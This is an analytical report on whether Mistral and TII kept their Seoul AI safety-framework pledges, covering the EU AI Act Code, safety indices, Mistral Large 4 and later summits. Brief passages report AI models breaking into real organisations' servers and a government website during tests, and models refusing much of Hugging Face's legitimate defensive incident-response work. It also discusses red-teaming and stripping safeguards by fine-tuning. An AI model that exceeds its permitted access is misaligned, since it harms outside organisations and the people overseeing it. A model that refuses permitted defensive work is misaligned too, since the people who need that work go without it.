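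The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's full text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 developers. In their view, the core of the Act's definition is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments use the same words to define frontier AI. The drafters worried that the compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

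The Act already has a procedure for borderline cases, which the Seoul text lacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that the model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the strict duties apply. The Commission can also classify a model itself if the developer has not reported it. Developers should estimate the compute before a large training run begins, so they cannot wait until training is over, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

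It is therefore difficult to argue both that Mistral's models were too far from the frontier to count and that the Code replaced its Seoul promise. The Code did not require a framework for models that far from the frontier, so nothing would have replaced the one Mistral had promised. If the models did count, the Seoul promise clearly covered them too. Mistral could still argue that the EU had drawn a clearer line than Seoul and that it was on the exempt side. But Epoch AI's central estimate puts Mistral Large 2 at about twice the threshold, though with a wide margin of error, and Mistral wrote in its own playbook that "we have built a frontier AI company in Europe."

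### What the Code's framework contains

For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework explains which safeguards each tier would require and how the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every developer must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

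The framework must also state when the developer will run quick tests during a model's development, who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the document will be updated. The developer must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. Under the Seoul text, signatories agreed to monitor how close they were to a threshold, but not to forecast when they would reach it.

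The developer then applies the framework to each model before release. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it. This closely resembles the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. The Code also requires a separate report on each model, in which the developer justifies its decision and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

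Suppose a developer realised on 1 September 2026 that a planned model would pass 10^25 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 September. If it notified on that day, it would have to give the framework final internal approval by 13 October and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It would then have five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy, which means by 20 October at the latest. The report on the model would normally be due by the day of release.

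The Code lets smaller companies put less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. If Mistral qualifies as a small or mid-sized company under EU rules, these allowances partly address the worry that only large American developers can afford to comply.

### When the public sees a summary

None of these steps requires the developer to publish the framework. Measure 10.2 requires a published summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards from that summary. A framework can therefore satisfy the Code even if the public sees only a shortened version or nothing.

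The measure does not specify who judges what is necessary, so the developer presumably decides first. A company could reason that the AI Office has the full document and that publishing a summary would not make anyone safer. But publication could also be considered necessary because the chapter depends on outside evaluators, researchers and companies that build on a model, who could all work better if they knew the developer's thresholds. The chapter's measures are also meant to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk, which the AI Office could cite to press for publication in most cases.

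The chapter also exempts a developer from publishing a summary of its framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model must perform no more than negligibly better than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model.

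Mistral Large 2 is old enough to serve as Mistral's reference model, if there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. But a new flagship would normally be more capable than a model from 2024, so the exemption would mostly cover smaller releases. Mistral could try to use a stronger open-weight model from another company, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was available before the chapter. But besides the weights, Mistral would need all the information necessary for a full risk assessment of that model, and developers rarely publish that much.

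### The two promises compared

| | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Thresholds for intolerable risk, safeguards, a process for holding back a model | The same elements, plus measurable tiers, four compulsory risks and forecasts |
| Recipient | The public, with sensitive details going to trusted actors such as the home government | The AI Office, which gets an unredacted copy |
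| Publicity | A published framework | A summary, only where necessary |
| Trigger | A fixed deadline, the Paris summit | A model that reaches the compute threshold or that the Commission classifies as a systemic risk |
| Penalty | None | Fines for breaking the Act |

The Code is tougher than the Seoul promise in most respects. Its measurable tiers address some of the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in the published frameworks. It also has a regulator, the AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

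But the Seoul commitments were meant to let the public see how a developer would decide that a model was too dangerous, and the Code does not guarantee this. A framework sent only to the AI Office might make Mistral's models safer than a published one would, but journalists, researchers and Mistral's customers could not check whether the company had followed it. The Seoul clause on sharing sensitive details privately with a government is hard to read as covering an entire framework.

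The Code may explain Mistral's silence after July 2025 better than the missed deadline. Once a company has signed an official code and a regulator can request its framework, it may see little benefit in also publishing the framework for a summit that ended months earlier. That would be understandable, though the Seoul text called for signatories to explain changes of approach publicly.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

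The Act has lighter rules for some open-weight models. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation that the Act requires from others, unless the model carries systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already applied the exemption only to models without systemic risk.

The licence must also meet the Act's conditions, so downloadable weights alone are not enough. Mistral Large 2 would probably not qualify, because commercial users needed a paid licence. The exemption could matter for newer models. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported another downloadable release in October, but it is unclear whether that model reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

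The safety chapter makes one large concession to open release. A developer has to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available for download. The chapter is stricter on misuse. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and developers must test for as much as a likely misuser could get out of the model. The chapter's examples of safeguards include withholding the weights from download at first. A developer following the chapter would have to test Mensch's belief that opening models carries no risk before each release of a systemic-risk model.

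### No public record of a filing

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Searches found no such list, and no public sign that Mistral has notified a model or filed a framework. This is only weak evidence that Mistral has done neither, because frameworks go to the AI Office in confidence and *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, makes the list subject to the protection of trade secrets.

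The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under the Act. Knowing who received those questions would help to settle Mistral's status, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether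 they had received requests.

The Act clearly requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Mistral has published at least one. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers a small model called Ministral 3. One summary does not prove much about Mistral's general practice, but it illustrates a binding duty to publish. The Code contains no equally firm duty to publish safety frameworks.

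### TII and the Act

TII is not on the Commission's list of signatories of the Code. This is weak evidence about its attitude to safety, since only one Seoul signatory from outside Europe and the United States, Cohere, is on the list. G42, which is also based in Abu Dhabi, published a framework but is not on the list either.

The Act can still apply to TII. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The rules explicitly include public authorities and agencies, so TII would not be exempt as a state body. They also cover models supplied free of charge, as TII's are. Steptoe reports that a model counts as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, which would seem to cover a Falcon model that Europeans can download.

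The duties for a model without systemic risk are modest. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. TII might avoid the documentation if its licences count as free and open-source, which is debatable because most of them restrict how people may use the models. Mätzler also notes that the AI Office expects developers to have appointed a representative, a requirement aimed at companies based outside the EU.

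The Act requires a safety framework from TII only if TII offers a systemic-risk model in Europe. Falcon 180B, the largest model TII had released by the Paris summit, was well below the compute threshold for such models. TII therefore had no EU framework to replace the one it promised at Seoul. Even the Act's lighter duties do not apply to its older Falcon models until August 2027.

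## What Mistral and TII have published since the summit

By early December 2026, 22 months after the Paris summit, neither Mistral nor TII appeared to have published a safety framework. The evidence for this is stronger in Mistral's case. The Future of Life Institute looked for a Mistral framework for its July 2026 AI Safety Index and found none as of 3 June, and nothing Mistral has added to its legal and documentation pages since then seems to be one. The index doesn't cover TII, so the latest outside check on it is METR's December 2025 list.

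Mistral has published several narrower documents. When it released its Mistral 3 models in December 2025, it pointed customers to technical documentation on its AI Governance Hub. According to *Ministral 3 3B*, AIAL's evaluation of the training-data summary for one of those models, Mistral last updated the summary on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules.

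The closest thing to a framework is Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* page, where the company promises to build preventive measures into how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. Its commitments include testing throughout development whether models can be pushed to produce abuse material, and using the results in training. A safety framework would contain similar promises for weapons and cyberattacks, so Mistral evidently does not object in principle to making public commitments about testing.

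### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered evidence from public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

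| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for current harms | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
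| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Mistral came last the first time it appeared in the index. It received an F in five areas and a D- in the sixth, information sharing. The institute recommended that Mistral publish a full framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It also wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI instead of setting out a strategy for controlling it.

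Much of this result follows from the missing framework. One of the six areas covers grades for safety frameworks, and another includes an indicator for whether a company kept its Seoul promise. The index therefore confirms that Mistral published very little, but it is not independent evidence that the company's models are dangerous. The institute acknowledges that public documents make it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral could have described unpublished work in the survey, but it did not respond, and neither did xAI, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

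The grade for current harms depends less on what a company chooses to publish, because it draws on safety benchmarks that outside groups run on the models. Mistral and DeepSeek did significantly worse on these than the other seven. The benchmarks cover behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and staying honest under pressure. One reviewer warned that the area was not a fully representative measure of harm.

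Mistral's complaint to Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts has some basis. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which a developer can hardly do once people have downloaded the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both scored more than two and a half times as high as Mistral, although Z.ai had not published a framework either. The index also covers whistleblowing policies, which open-weight developers can publish as easily as other companies.

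### Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford ran a narrower test in December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a developer one point for each item of information it discloses about a model. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* covers Mistral Medium 3, a model from May 2025 whose weights Mistral did not release.

Mistral scored zero on all nine indicators about risks and mitigations. The researchers found no list of the risks it had considered while developing the model, no results from risk tests, no account of outside testing before release and no evidence of how well its mitigations worked. Mistral also scored zero for risk thresholds, the part of a framework emphasized most in the Seoul text. It got one point for describing how it protects model weights from theft and another for publishing test results on the model's abilities, including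 more than a dozen benchmarks.

For seven of those ten zeros, the scoring rules also award the point to a developer that says it does nothing. Mistral could have earned the point for thresholds by stating that it did not use explicit thresholds when deciding on a release. These zeros therefore show only that Mistral did not disclose its practices, and it may or may not have had thresholds. The model was closed, so open release cannot explain the zeros.

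### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4, Mistral's biggest and most capable model, is the best test of what the company discloses without a safety framework. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026, said the weights would follow by the end of the month, and released them on 29 October. The model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, was also open-weight, with 675 billion parameters, and Mistral (2025) now directs new users to Large 4.

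Large 4 has one trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a figure of 52 billion for the released version. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres.

Mistral does not appear to have disclosed how many tokens it used, so outsiders cannot calculate the training compute. Under the six-times rule, which counts only the active parameters, the model would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens:

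10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 tokens

With 52 billion active parameters, it would take about 32 trillion tokens. Either figure is roughly twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but not implausible for a newer model. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. At 30% to 50% of that speed, which Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs, 3,800 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 24 to 41 days. Mistral may not have used all the chips for that long, but five or six weeks would be a short run for a company's flagship model. Large 4 is quite likely above the threshold, and Mistral's extra training after the preview would also count towards the total.

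If so, the Act presumes that Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, and the Code required Mistral to have a framework and send it to the AI Office. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public has not seen. Mistral's compliance pages classify Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. This suggests that Mistral did not consider Large 3 to be above the threshold, which the model would have reached at about 41 trillion training tokens. But the label is not conclusive, because every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model.

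### What Mistral claimed about hacking

Cybersecurity was one of the main selling points of Large 4. At the preview, Mistral called it one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. It ranked among the top five on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that measures how well models find and fix flaws in real software. It also solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions.

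These were impressive results for a model that trailed the leaders in other areas. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the released version scored 41% on a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral also overstated some of its claims. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but in a chart Mistral published the same day, Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Chinese models with 56% and 57%.

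Mistral presented this ability as protection for defenders. Several leading closed models scored near zero on one test because they refused to reproduce a software flaw, which defenders often have to do before they can fix it. Nolan gives a real example from July, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during testing. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to help them respond, but the models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

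Stock also argued that customers need models that nobody can take away. In June, an American export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Once the weights are public, he said, "it's impossible to cut off access". A hospital or bank might well value that, but Mistral also cannot cut off access for someone who uses the model to commit crimes.

### What Mistral disclosed about testing

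Mistral did more before releasing Large 4 than it is known to have done for its early models. During the three weeks between the preview and the release, it had "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" red-team the model, deliberately probing it for dangerous behaviour. They used a version with less moderation and greater hacking abilities. Testing such a version is sensible for an open-weight model, because it resembles what a skilled user could obtain by removing the safeguards.

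When Mistral released the weights, it reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking across three public sets of test prompts, the highest rate Mistral had measured among open models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, refused 94%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51%. Mistral thus had evidence that a model can help defenders and still refuse most requests from attackers.

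But the refusal rate is for the model as Mistral shipped it, and Mistral does not seem to have published a rate for a copy retrained to refuse less. The red-teaming could have shown how much damage such a copy might do, but its findings do not seem to be public either. It is also unclear which version the testers used. Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, and its score on the coding-agent test rose from 28% to 41%, so the model people downloaded was noticeably more capable than the preview.

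A framework would have settled several of these points in advance. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a sample framework, modelled on the EU's Code of Practice, that developers could adapt. It has sections on reporting each model's risks, assigning responsibility for them and preparing for serious incidents. The table compares the usual contents of a framework with what Mistral disclosed about Large 4.

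| | In a framework, before testing | Disclosed for Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | A list of severe risks, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious hacking |
| Threshold | The ability or level of risk that would stop a release | None found |
| Tests | Which tests the developer will run, including without safeguards | Red-teaming with reduced moderation; refusal rates |
| Outside testers | How they are involved | Described by type, with no published findings |
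| Decision | Who decides, and what happens if the model fails | A release date announced before the testing was complete |

The last row is the most important. On 6 October Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month, while red-teaming was still under way, and it did not say publicly which results would make it wait. It may have had an internal rule, and the state authorities may have told it that they saw no problem. But without a public threshold, nobody outside can tell whether the test results could have stopped the release.

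Under Meta's rule of April 2026, a model that scores above 75% on simple hacking puzzles gets harder tests before release. Large 4 scored 93% on Cybench, a different set of puzzles, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a company with a rule like Meta's would have treated that score as a reason for further testing, whereas Mistral used it to advertise the model. Cybench is also one of the tests in METR's template for developers behind the frontier, and after that score it would be hard to describe Large 4 as too weak to need a full assessment.

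### Shieldstral

Mistral's main safety product of 2026 is Shieldstral, a model that checks the content going into and out of other models. *Introducing Shieldstral*, published on 4 August, describes an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. Companies can use it commercially for free.

Most models of this kind learn a fixed list of harmful categories, and a company that wants a different list has to retrain them. Shieldstral's user instead writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and supplies the text or image to be judged. The model calculates one number for "yes" and one for "no" and converts the two into a score between 0 and 1:

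score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the number for "yes" is higher by 2, the score is about 0.88. The user chooses the score at which to block content, so a security firm can be more permissive than a mental-health service. To teach the model to apply unfamiliar rules, Mistral had another model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a very similar one. In Mistral's own tests, Shieldstral matches or beats open moderation models up to seven times its size.

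Shieldstral is useful, and it fits Mensch's long-held view that whoever builds an application is responsible for safety. But the operator chooses the rule and decides whether to use the tool, so it does nothing about people who intend harm. It also cannot help Mistral decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Mensch's statements in 2026

Mensch now talks about the risks of AI agents, whereas in 2024 he told TIME that his models had predictable capabilities. On 29 September, some months after he warned French legislators about cyberattacks, he told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said companies needed systems to contain them, and that Mistral gave its business customers tools to monitor their agents.

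In the same interview he said the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He had some grounds for the charge. In July Anthropic had described three cases in which its models got onto the internet during a test and broke into real organisations' systems, and in September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. A company that warns the world about AI but lets this happen can be accused of not looking after its own models first.

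But people know about the three Anthropic cases because Anthropic described them. The day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards, which is roughly what all the signatories promised at Seoul. Mensch may be right that his competitors were careless, but Mistral has not published standards that would let anyone judge whether it is more careful.

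Constantin reported that Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap very significantly. This expectation gives Mistral more reason to plan for dangerous capabilities than it had in February 2025.

### Falcon models since the summit

TII has continued to release Falcon models but has said much less publicly about their risks or safety. In May 2025, three months after the summit, it introduced Falcon-H1, a family of models with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters that combines two designs to process long texts more efficiently. The same month it released Falcon Arabic, with 7 billion parameters, and in January 2026 it released Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model of the same size. People can download the Falcon-H1 models, like Falcon 3, under a licence with an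 acceptable-use policy. TII promoted them mainly for efficiency, claiming that they matched larger models. TII is not publicly known to have tested the models for severe risks or to have set conditions under which it would have withheld one.

TII trained the Falcon-H1 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the largest model saw all of them, its training compute was:

6 × (3.4 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

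This is about five times the figure for Falcon 3 and almost the same as for Falcon 180B, so TII had returned to training runs on the scale of 2023. A run less than three times as large would reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, a frontier model released three months before Falcon-H1, is more than a hundred times higher, so TII could still have covered its models with the short kind of framework in METR's template.

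### New Delhi and the Paris Call

The next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026, did not follow up the Seoul promises. According to Fortune (2026), one of its few tangible results was a set of voluntary pledges for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the first, in which companies agreed to produce evidence about how people use AI. The second concerns testing models in more languages and local settings. Neither deals with severe risks or safety frameworks, so the commitments did not replace the Seoul text.

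Brookings (2026) concluded that the summit had moved the international agenda from AI safety towards its spread and adoption. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports the Indian IT minister's statement that leading frontier companies had joined the commitments, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam and Soket. It is unclear whether Mistral or TII was among them.

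On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought governments and companies together around the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The participants also pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). There is no evidence that TII signed.

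The pledge to test for dangerous capabilities overlaps with what Mistral agreed to at Seoul two and a half years earlier. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the new text had no means of enforcement, and people had said the same of the Seoul commitments. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is harder to reconcile with Mistral's business. Mistral can give customers a way to stop an agent. But it put the weights of Large 4 online eleven days before the meeting, and it cannot shut down the copies that other people run.
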